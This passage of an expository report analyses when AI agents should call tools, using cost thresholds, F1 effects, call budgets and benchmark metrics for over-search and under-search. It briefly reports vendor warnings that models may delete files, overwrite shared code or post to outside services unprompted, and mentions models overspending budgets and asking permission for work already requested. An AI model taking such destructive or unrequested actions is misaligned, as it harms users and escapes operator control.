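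The same formula gives a value for α, the confidence level above which Wang, Qian and colleagues would have a model answer without a tool. If a call is warranted whenever the model would fail alone, α is *m*/(*n* + *m*), or about 95% for the search. Cheng and colleagues' strict test, which gives the model ten unaided attempts, works roughly like an α of 93%. That would suit a tool for which a missed call is about 13 times as bad as a needless one.

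The costs can be approximate. If a missed search cost 10 or 40 units instead of 20, the threshold would be 9% or 2%, still far below the threshold for the payment. Errors in *p* can matter more. Suppose an agent puts the probability at 95% for a group of payments, but only 80% of them are warranted. It will make them all, at an average cost of 10 per payment, when holding back would have cost an average of 4. A high AUROC doesn't rule this out, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not on whether calls scored at 95% are warranted 95% of the time.

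### What to include in each cost

The fee for a search can be very small. In *To Call or Not to Call*, GPT-5.5 decided for itself whether to search for each of the 500 names. The paper's wording is ambiguous, but the whole run seems to have cost $5.80, including $0.94 for the search tool. The model searched for about 160 names, so each search cost about 0.6 cents. At that price, a wrong answer that costs the user 12 cents is 20 times as expensive as a search. Searching for the other 340 names would have added about $2 in fees, plus the cost of processing the results, and raised the average score by one point.

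A needless search can also spoil a correct answer. If that happened one time in ten, and a wrong answer cost 20 units, the average needless search would cost 3 units instead of 1, and the threshold would rise from 5% to 13%. Some needed searches also fail to improve the answer. If only half helped, missing one would cost about 10 units on average, and the threshold would rise to about 23%. A developer who counts only the search fee will therefore set the threshold too low, especially for a model that uses search results badly.

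### The thresholds implied by accuracy and F1

A developer who sets the threshold to get the best score on a test is also choosing a ratio of costs, perhaps without realising it. If the score is accuracy, every error counts equally, so *n* equals *m* and the threshold is 50%. That threshold is far too high for the search in the two invented cases and far too low for the payment.

For F1, the threshold depends on how good the agent is. F1 is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), and the denominator is the number of calls the agent made plus the number of requests that warranted one. If the agent makes one more call, with probability *p* of being warranted, the numerator rises by 2*p* on average and the denominator rises by 1. The extra call therefore improves F1 only if 2*p* is larger than the current F1, which means *p* must be more than half the current F1.

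Lipton and colleagues proved that the threshold that maximises F1 is half the highest F1 the agent can achieve, provided its probabilities are accurate. If the highest achievable F1 is 0.80, the threshold is 40%, which amounts to treating a missed call as 1.5 times as bad as a needless one. If it is 0.50, the threshold is 25%, and a missed call counts as three times as bad. To maximise F1, an agent that is worse at recognising when to call should therefore call more readily, even though a mistaken payment does just as much harm whichever agent makes it.

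Since F1 can't exceed 1, this threshold can't exceed 50%, so an agent tuned for F1 never requires better than even odds that a call is needed before making it. Such a low threshold is dangerous for an irreversible payment. It is in the right direction for lookups where a needless call does little harm, although 40% is still much too high for the search in the example.

The decision on one request can also depend on the other requests in the test. In an example from Lipton and colleagues, a case has a 10% probability of being positive. If that is the highest probability in its batch, labelling the case positive gives the best expected F1. If the batch instead has many other cases, each with a probability of 50%, the best F1 is about 0.67 and the threshold is about 33%, so the same case should be labelled negative. If each type of error had a fixed cost, the threshold would be the same in both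 batches.

Averaging F1 over many categories can make this worse. Lipton and colleagues studied a system that tags biomedical articles with subject labels chosen from a set of 26,853. When the system lacked the information to predict a rare label, the threshold that maximised average F1 made it apply that label frequently. Similarly, if a developer tuned an agent to maximise the average of its F1 scores for each tool, the agent could often call a payment tool that is rarely needed.

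F-beta is a version of F1 with an adjustable weight, β, which sets how many times as important recall is as precision:

F-beta = (1 + β²)TP / [(1 + β²)TP + β²FN + FP]

Lipton and colleagues note that their results extend to F-beta. The same steps as for F1 give a threshold equal to the best achievable F-beta divided by 1 + β².

| Score used for tuning | Threshold if the best achievable score is 0.80 | Highest possible threshold |
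|---|---|---|
| F-beta with β = 2 | 16% | 20% |
| F1 (β = 1) | 40% | 50% |
| F-beta with β = 0.5 | 64% | 80% |

A developer could therefore use a large β for searches and a small one for payments. A threshold of 91% would require a β below about 0.32. But the threshold would still depend on how good the agent was, so the developer would have to choose a new β whenever it improved.

Adding up the costs directly, as *n* × FP + *m* × FN, is simpler. The table does this for the two invented office assistants from the start of the report. Each received 1,000 requests, 200 of which warranted a call. The eager one made 240 needless calls and missed 10 warranted ones, and the reluctant one made 16 and missed 80.

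| Type of call | Eager system | Reluctant system | Always calling | Never calling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search (*n* = 1, *m* = 20) | 440 | 1,616 | 800 | 4,000 |
| Payment (*n* = 50, *m* = 5) | 12,050 | 1,200 | 40,000 | 1,000 |

The reluctant system has higher accuracy and F1, but for searches its errors cost nearly four times as much as the eager system's. For payments it is much better than the eager system, but its 16 needless payments are still enough to make it cost more than a system that never makes a payment.

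### Asking the user first

An agent that is unsure about a payment can also ask the user. This has its own cost, *a*, because it interrupts the user and delays the task. If the answer settles whether to make the call, asking costs *a* whatever the answer is. It is the cheapest option when *a* is less than both (1 − *p*)*n* and *pm*, which happens when *p* is in this range:

*a*/*m* < *p* < 1 − *a*/*n*

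With *a* = 1, the agent should ask about the payment when the probability that it is warranted is between 20% and 98%. Below 20% it should do nothing, and above 98% it should pay. Being able to ask raises the threshold for paying without confirmation from 91% to 98%. At a probability of 80%, the expected cost is 10 for paying, 4 for doing nothing and 1 for asking.

Asking about the web search is never worthwhile here, because the question is as bad as a needless search. The agent might as well search.

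The calculation assumes that the user reads the question and knows the answer. Someone who has to approve dozens of actions a day may start approving them automatically, and then asking takes time but prevents few errors. Asking about low-stakes calls can therefore make questions about high-stakes ones less useful.

### Spending a limited number of calls

Developers sometimes limit the number of calls instead of setting a threshold. If an agent can make only 200 calls for 500 requests, it should ideally use them on the 200 requests where a call would help most. The expected benefit of the least helpful of those 200 calls then acts as the threshold.

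Wu and colleagues tested how well models keep to such a limit. They gave each model an imaginary $10,000 for 500 questions and varied the price of a call. At $50 a call, the model could afford 200 calls. In one version, they also told the model how many calls it had left, and in the other the model had to work this out from the price and the number of calls it had already made.

Most models made fewer calls as the price rose, but they still tended to overspend. Qwen3-30B-A3B kept closest to its budget, followed by GPT-OSS. Gemma and Qwen3-30B-IT often went over budget even when calls cost more than $50. None of the models controlled their spending when they had to calculate for themselves how many calls they had left. Most gained slightly more from their searches when the prompt didn't mention cost.

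The models also chose poorly which questions to use their calls on. With very small budgets, GPT-OSS, Llama and Mistral sometimes picked the name where a search would help most, but their choices moved further from the ideal as the budget grew. This comparison is harsh because the researchers worked out the ideal choices in hindsight, while the models saw one question at a time and couldn't know whether a later one would need a search more.

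The researchers then ranked the questions with a probe that predicted whether the model needed help. They compared the probe's choices with the model's own at limits of 20%, 40% and 80% of questions, counting only the model's first calls up to the limit. The table gives the results for the 500 names at the 40% limit. The first column gives the estimated score if each model searched for a random 40% of the names, calculated from its scores when it never searched and when it always did.

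| Model | Random 40% (estimate) | Model's own choice | Ranked by the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-30B-IT | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Mistral3.1-24B | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.71 |

Qwen3-30B-IT, Llama and Gemma did about as well as random choice would have, because they searched for nearly every name and so used up their calls on the names that came first. GPT-OSS matched the probe while searching for only 30% of the names. Mistral never chose to search. Its five-point gain with the probe came from searching at all, because the probe's choices were no better than random.

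The gains were smaller at the 20% limit, where five models improved by one to three points and GPT-OSS lost two. At 80%, five models improved and Gemma's score stayed the same. But the probe made more searches than GPT-OSS and Mistral did on their own, which accounts for at least part of their improvement.

The probe was far more useful for multiplication with a calculator. With calls on 400 of the 1,000 problems, Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 0.66 when it chose the problems itself and 0.82 when the probe was used to choose them. It scored 0.42 without a calculator, so 400 calls could raise its score to at most 0.82. Almost all of the calls made with the probe must therefore have been on problems that the model would have got wrong.

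The probe's full results are mixed, though Wu and colleagues describe its improvement as consistent. On questions that people had asked ChatGPT, the probe helped two of the six models at the 40% limit, hurt three and made no difference to one. On word problems with large numbers, it lowered Mistral's score from 0.51 to 0.43. The probe ranked problems by need, but Mistral often got problems wrong when it used the calculator, so more calls lowered its score. Ranking problems by predicted benefit gave only small, inconsistent improvements over the models' own decisions.

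### How developers can adjust tool use

Developers who use a commercial model usually can't set a threshold of 5% or 91%, but they can use instructions and settings, suggested by the company that makes the model, that make calls more or less likely. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* offers two opposite instructions. One tells the model to infer what the user most likely wants and go ahead, using tools to find missing details. The other tells it to give information and recommendations, and to change files only when the user clearly asks.

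Anthropic warns that "If in doubt, use [tool]" leads to too many calls, and suggests telling the model to use the tool when it would improve its understanding of the problem. By the threshold rule, "if in doubt" is a reasonable instruction for a search that uses few resources but would do harm if skipped, and a bad one for a payment. Developers who wrote emphatic instructions because older models called tools too rarely may find that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 call them too often, and Anthropic advises softening the language.

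Many models also have an effort setting, which controls how much they reason before answering and affects how readily they use tools. Raising it can lead to unnecessary searches on tasks that are open-ended or have no clear stopping point, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5*. Lowering it can cause missed calls, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1へのプロンプト*, a Japanese guide to prompting Claude Fable 5.1, lists answering from memory without searching as a possible problem at low effort. The guide also lists making unrequested fixes and asking permission to do work the user has already requested. A single setting is unlikely to correct both too little searching and too much editing, which can occur in the same model.

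Some of the advice sets different standards for different tools, consistent with the threshold rule. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the guide to GPT-5 advises handing the task back to the user more readily for purchases and payments than for searches. Using the terms above, an agent with *a* = 1 should ask about a payment if the chance that the payment is wrong exceeds 2%, but should never ask about a search. OpenAI's tips for coding with GPT-5 include a sample instruction not to ask the user to confirm assumptions, because the agent can always adjust later. That makes sense for editing a draft program, where mistakes are easy to undo, but not for deleting the only copy of a file.

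Anthropic makes the same distinction in its advice on Claude Opus 4.6. It warns that without guidance, the model may delete files, overwrite shared code or post to outside services. It suggests encouraging the model to take local, easily reversed actions, such as editing a file or running a test, and telling it to ask before doing anything destructive or visible to other people.

For searches, OpenAI recommends a "retrieval budget", which is a rule for when to stop. The agent starts with one broad search and searches again only for a good reason, such as a missing fact, a document it has to read or a request for exhaustive coverage. Improving the wording or adding examples doesn't justify another search. This fits the threshold rule, because a successful first search makes it less likely that a second is needed. A fixed limit on the number of calls is cruder. The Decoder gives the example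 of allowing two calls and then letting the model proceed even if it is still uncertain. This saves money but could stop the agent before it makes a search it needs.

For payments, Anthropic recommends instructing the model never to send money, even when someone says they have checked and approved the payment. The model prepares the request and a person releases it. This rule is stricter than any threshold below 100%, including the 98% in the earlier example, and it doesn't rely on the agent's own estimate of whether the payment is right. Developers whose agents are meant to send payments can leave out this prohibition, but Anthropic then advises having a person approve each payment. Anthropic also notes that an instruction only guides the model and can't enforce anything. A developer who wants to be certain that the agent never pays anyone on its own can give it a tool that queues payments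 for approval, and no tool that can move money.

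## Counting errors when a task takes many calls

A refund usually takes several tool calls. The agent may have to find the customer, find her order, check that it qualifies and then pay her back. If evaluators recorded only whether the agent called a tool on this request, an agent that made one of the four calls would get the same mark as one that made them all. They therefore count calls instead of requests, and compare the calls the agent made with a reference, a list of calls that would complete the task.

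### Precision and recall for single calls

Suppose the reference contains those four calls and the agent makes five.

| Call the agent made | In the reference? |
|---|---|
| Find the customer | Yes |
| Find the order | Yes |
| Find the order again | No, it repeats an earlier call |
| Look up the delivery date | No |
| Issue the refund | Yes |

The agent made three of the four reference calls, so its recall is 75%. Three of its five calls match the reference, so its precision is 60%. It missed the eligibility check, which matters more than the other calls, but recall gives every call the same weight.

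Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *M³-Bench*, apply this method to tasks that start from a picture, such as finding the prices of the products on a shop shelf. They add up the calls across all tasks before dividing:

recall = Σ *M* / Σ *R*

precision = Σ *M* / Σ *C*

For each task, *M* is the number of matched calls, *R* the number in the reference and *C* the number the agent made. To find the matches, software turns each call into text and pairs it with at most one reference call that uses the same tool and has similar enough arguments. The order doesn't matter, so an agent that issues a refund before checking eligibility still gets full recall. M³-Bench has a separate score for order.

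The table shows four of the tested models, all from 2025. F1 is calculated from the published recall and precision. Four language models scored each agent's task completion from 0 to 1.

| Model | Calls per task | Recall | Precision | F1 | Task completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14.8 | 62.7% | 26.4% | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| Grok 4 | 7.6 | 46.5% | 38.7% | 0.42 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.0 | 50.1% | 44.9% | 0.47 | 0.52 |
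| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 2.7 | 19.3% | 48.0% | 0.28 | 0.41 |

The references average 6.3 calls. GPT-5 made more than twice that many, and Claude 4.5 Haiku made fewer than half. GPT-5 had the highest task completion of the models tested, although four others had a higher F1. Its extra calls seem to have done little harm, at least according to the judges.

Three quarters of its calls count against its precision, but some of them may not have been needless in the strict sense. A call with a wrong argument fails to match the references even if the agent was right to make a call. A language model also removed failed and repeated calls from the references, so an agent that retries after an error loses precision each time.

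Counting calls this way also leaves true negatives undefined, because nobody can list all the calls an agent rightly didn't make. An evaluator must therefore divide the run into separate decisions before calculating no-call accuracy or the Matthews coefficient.

### When one mistake spoils later calls

Some calls need the result of an earlier call. In *TRAJECT-Bench* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025), for example, one tool returns airport codes and another uses a code to look up the airport. An agent that skips the first call can't properly make the second, so one bad decision counts as two missed calls.

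A bad decision can also cause both missed and needless calls. *Beyond Retrieval Failure* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the question "Who married the publisher of the abolitionist newspaper The North Star?" The publisher was Frederick Douglass. An agent may settle on William Cooper Nell, who only wrote for the paper, and spend its remaining searches on Nell's marriage. Those searches are needless, and the agent misses the search for Douglass's wife.

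Needless calls can accumulate after a single error. *SearchAuditor* (2026) found that search agents in failed runs made an average of 16.7 more tool calls after the error that decided the outcome. Counting each call separately would treat these as many faults, although correcting one decision might have prevented most of them.

When an agent misses information, it can also be hard to tell whether the agent never searched for it or the search engine was unable to find it. Wei and colleagues separated some of these cases by giving an agent a checklist of the sub-questions it still had to answer, while keeping the search engine and documents the same. If the agent then found a passage it had missed before, the search engine must have been able to return it all along.

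On 1,000 questions, the number of wrong answers blamed on a missing passage fell from 382 to 234 with the checklist. Total wrong answers fell only from 551 to 533, because the agent more often settled a sub-question too early or gave up. Part of the drop from 382 to 234 also comes from how Wei and colleagues labeled failures. If the agent with the checklist ticked off a sub-question before it had the evidence, they classed the failure as a reasoning error, even when a passage was still missing.

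### How small errors add up

An agent that rarely misses a call can still fail to finish many long tasks. If it makes each required call with probability *r*, and its errors are independent, it makes all *n* required calls with probability *r*^*n*. With a recall of 95% and ten required calls, this probability is 0.95^10, or about 60%.

| Recall per call | 3 required calls | 5 required calls | 10 required calls | 20 required calls |
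|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 97% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

Needless calls add up in the same way. An agent with a 2% chance of making a needless payment at each of ten points in a task has an 18% chance of making at least one.

Errors aren't always independent. Suppose an agent has an average recall of 95% on tasks that each need ten calls. If it misses every call on one task in twenty and none on the rest, it makes all ten calls on 95% of tasks. If it never misses more than one call per task, it makes all ten on only 50%. Evaluators should therefore report the share of tasks with no missed calls as well as the average recall.

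The calculation changes again if each call depends on the one before, so that the first omission blocks everything after it. The agent still makes all ten calls on 60% of tasks, but its average recall is now:

(0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95^10) / 10 ≈ 76%

An agent that makes a needed call 95% of the time when it has the chance would average 95% recall on ten separate lookups, but 76% on a chain of ten in which missing one call prevents all the later ones. The same agent could therefore have very different recall on two tests that use different kinds of task.

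In *AgentHop*, Park, Yoon and colleagues (2026) provide data for a rough check of how errors add up. They gave 19 models questions about scientific papers. Each model started from one paper and had to follow citations to find the one or two papers that held the answer. Recall was the share of questions for which the model opened a section of every paper it needed. If finding each paper were an independent event, recall for two papers would be the square of recall for one.

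| Model | Recall, one paper | Recall, two papers | Square of the one-paper recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.3% | 77.7% | 76.2% |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 86.8% | 75.2% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.3 codex | 81.2% | 62.3% | 65.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.8% | 64.3% | 65.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 62.1% | 52.1% | 38.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 47.0% | 46.0% | 22.1% |

The simple calculation comes within four points of the actual result for the four strongest models in the table. It is much too low for the other two, probably because on a given question they either find both papers or can't follow the citations at all. The one-paper and two-paper results also come from different questions. Recall here measures more than the decision to call, because a model can search for a paper and still fail to find it.

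### Repeated and exploratory calls

Ferguson, Bundy and Nuamah (2025), in *Exploring the Meta-level Reasoning of Large Language Models*, use a more flexible reference. Their questions, such as which country in Western Europe had the highest secondary school enrolment in 2017, draw on World Bank tables. To answer that question, an agent has to find the right table, get the code for each country, retrieve the values and pick the largest. The researchers call the necessary tool calls "essential actions" and don't require them in a fixed order.

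They also give credit for some calls that differ from the reference but do the same job. Asking whether 3 is less than 5 counts the same as asking whether 5 is greater than 3. Any search that finds the right table counts, whatever words the agent used. If the agent repeats a call with the same arguments, only the first call counts. That is reasonable for old statistics, which don't change during the task, but it would be wrong for a share price that the agent checks again three hours later.

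Some valid methods still lower an agent's score. An agent that calculates an average by adding the values and dividing the total, instead of using the tool for averages, scores slightly lower on both precision and recall. An agent that guesses a table's name, gets an error and then searches for the name scores lower on precision.

Models also lost recall by doing basic arithmetic without a tool. Ferguson and colleagues had told them to use a tool whenever one was available, so these counted as missed calls. Some would not count if judged by what each model could do alone, since the models sometimes got the sums right. The arithmetic tools still helped overall. When the researchers removed them, accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points even for Qwen 3 32B, the most accurate model.

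The published averages also suggest that models sometimes answered correctly without taking every action labeled essential. Qwen 3 32B answered 84% of the questions correctly with an average recall of 81%. If every correct answer had required all the essential actions, its average recall would have been at least 84%. Llama 3.3 70B shows a larger gap, with 39% of its answers correct and a recall of 28%. Its low scores came mainly from inventing table codes, which spoiled many later lookups.

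Exploratory calls are harder to label because an agent often can't tell whether it has found enough. In the test by Park and colleagues, several models, including Gemini-3 Flash and Kimi-K2.5, kept reading in 61% to 89% of cases after opening the one paper they needed. GPT-5.3 codex answered immediately in 47% of such cases. An evaluator with the answer key could call the extra reading needless. But on questions that required two papers, GPT-5.3 codex and GPT-5.4 had stopped too early in 34% to 44% of the cases where they failed to find both. Routinely reading one more paper might have prevented some of those failures.

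### Over-search and under-search

Researchers who study search agents often judge each step of a run without using a reference. They call a needless search "over-search" and a missed one "under-search". In *Search Wisely*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) split each run into steps in which the agent searched and steps in which it relied on what it already knew. For each search step, they asked the model to answer the same sub-question without searching, and counted the step as over-search if it could. For each step without a search, they checked the facts the model stated and counted an error as under-search.

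In a test of two agents built on the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, R1-Searcher could have done without 20.2% of its searches, and 63% of its steps without a search contained an error. The figures for Search-R1 were 27.7% and 34%.

The over-search rate is one minus precision. The under-search rate is the share of steps without a search that needed one, so it can't be converted to recall the same way, because recall divides by all the steps that needed a search. Suppose two agents each take 100 steps, and both have an over-search rate of 5% and an under-search rate of 40%. If the first searches on 80 steps, it makes 76 needed searches and misses 8, so its recall is 90%. If the second searches on 20, it makes 19 needed searches and misses 32, so its recall is 37%. Readers therefore need to know how often an agent searches to interpret its under-search rate.

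The label is also broad. A step without a search can go wrong because of bad logic, which a search wouldn't fix.

*Search Wisely* trains a model by rewarding a correct answer only if the model wrote its search queries with enough confidence, as measured by the probabilities it gave to the words. In a 3-billion-parameter model, this method reduced over-search from 21.1% to 19.9% and under-search from 42.0% to 34.7% compared with ordinary training.

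The same team's next method, *HiPRAG* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), judges the steps during training. If the final answer is correct and in the right format, the model earns a bonus that grows with the share of its steps that have neither error. The researchers also tried bonuses that counted only one of the errors. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, averaged over seven sets of questions.

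| Bonus during training | Correct answers | Over-search rate | Under-search rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 6.1% | 47.5% |
| For avoiding over-search only | 58.8% | 4.9% | 52.7% |
| For avoiding under-search only | 63.3% | 6.6% | 16.9% |
| For avoiding both | 64.1% | 4.9% | 38.1% |

Discouraging only needless searches led to more errors in the steps without a search, and accuracy fell slightly. Discouraging only missed searches gave most of the gain in accuracy, with a small rise in needless searches. Missed searches were the more important error to fix in this test, although training the model to avoid mistakes in its own statements may also have improved its reasoning.

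*HiPRAG* reports that training a 7-billion-parameter model with the bonus, rather than without it, reduced its over-search rate from 5.2% to 2.3% and its under-search rate from 43.3% to 32.6%. The paper also reports a larger drop in over-search, from over 27% to 2.3%, but this comparison is less fair because the first figure comes from earlier work that labelled the steps differently.

Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) retested HiPRAG in *SAAS* and got much worse results. HiPRAG searched on every question that the model could have answered without searching, and 19.5% of its searches came after it already had enough evidence. These rates measure something different from the 2.3%, because an agent may be unable to answer one of its own search queries from memory even when it could have answered the user's question without that search.

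Tang and colleagues' own method penalises every search on questions the model can answer without searching. On other questions, it penalises only searches beyond the fewest that any successful attempt used. Their 7-billion-parameter model averaged 0.97 searches per question, against 2.19 for HiPRAG, and its accuracy was about one point lower. On the Natural Questions set, the gap was 8 points (47.8% against 56.0%). Some of that gap may come from missed searches, but Tang and colleagues don't report an under-search rate.

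### When there is more than one right way

When a benchmark's reference lists only one way to complete a task, an agent that finds another can lose both precision and recall. Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) make this objection in *Beyond the Final Answer* and add that writing down every valid sequence would take far too much work.

One remedy is to design the test with fewer alternatives. He and colleagues removed tools that duplicated others and ignored the order of independent calls. This makes the scores more reliable, but real agents often have overlapping tools.

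Another approach is to let a language model decide whether a different route is acceptable. *Choosing Before Acting* (2026) instructs GPT-4o to treat the reference as one possible solution, accept other valid tools or orders, and penalise missing steps and stopping too early. Zhou and colleagues distrust such judges for scoring individual calls, because a judge may favour models trained like itself or fill gaps in the evidence from its own knowledge.

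Kim and colleagues measure efficiency without the reference. Once the agent has answered, a language model picks out the smallest set of tool results that supports the answer. The efficiency score is the size of that set divided by the number of results the agent collected. In tests with deliberately added needless steps, Claude Sonnet 4 labelled 95% of steps correctly and Llama-3.1-8B labelled 70%. But efficiency is a form of precision, and the method has no equivalent score for recall. In the refund example, it could flag the repeated lookup but not the missing eligibility check, because a call that the agent never made leaves no result to examine.

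Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, vary the maximum number of searches and measure the results across many questions. They don't label individual calls, partly because a model can switch between right and wrong answers as it searches. For OpenAI's o4-mini, accuracy on answerable questions rose sharply with the first search, peaked at about seven and then levelled off. On questions with no answer, such as who won the 2030 World Cup, the model became steadily less likely to decline to answer as searches increased. A developer could use these curves to set a limit on searches, but not to identify which searches in a particular run were needless.
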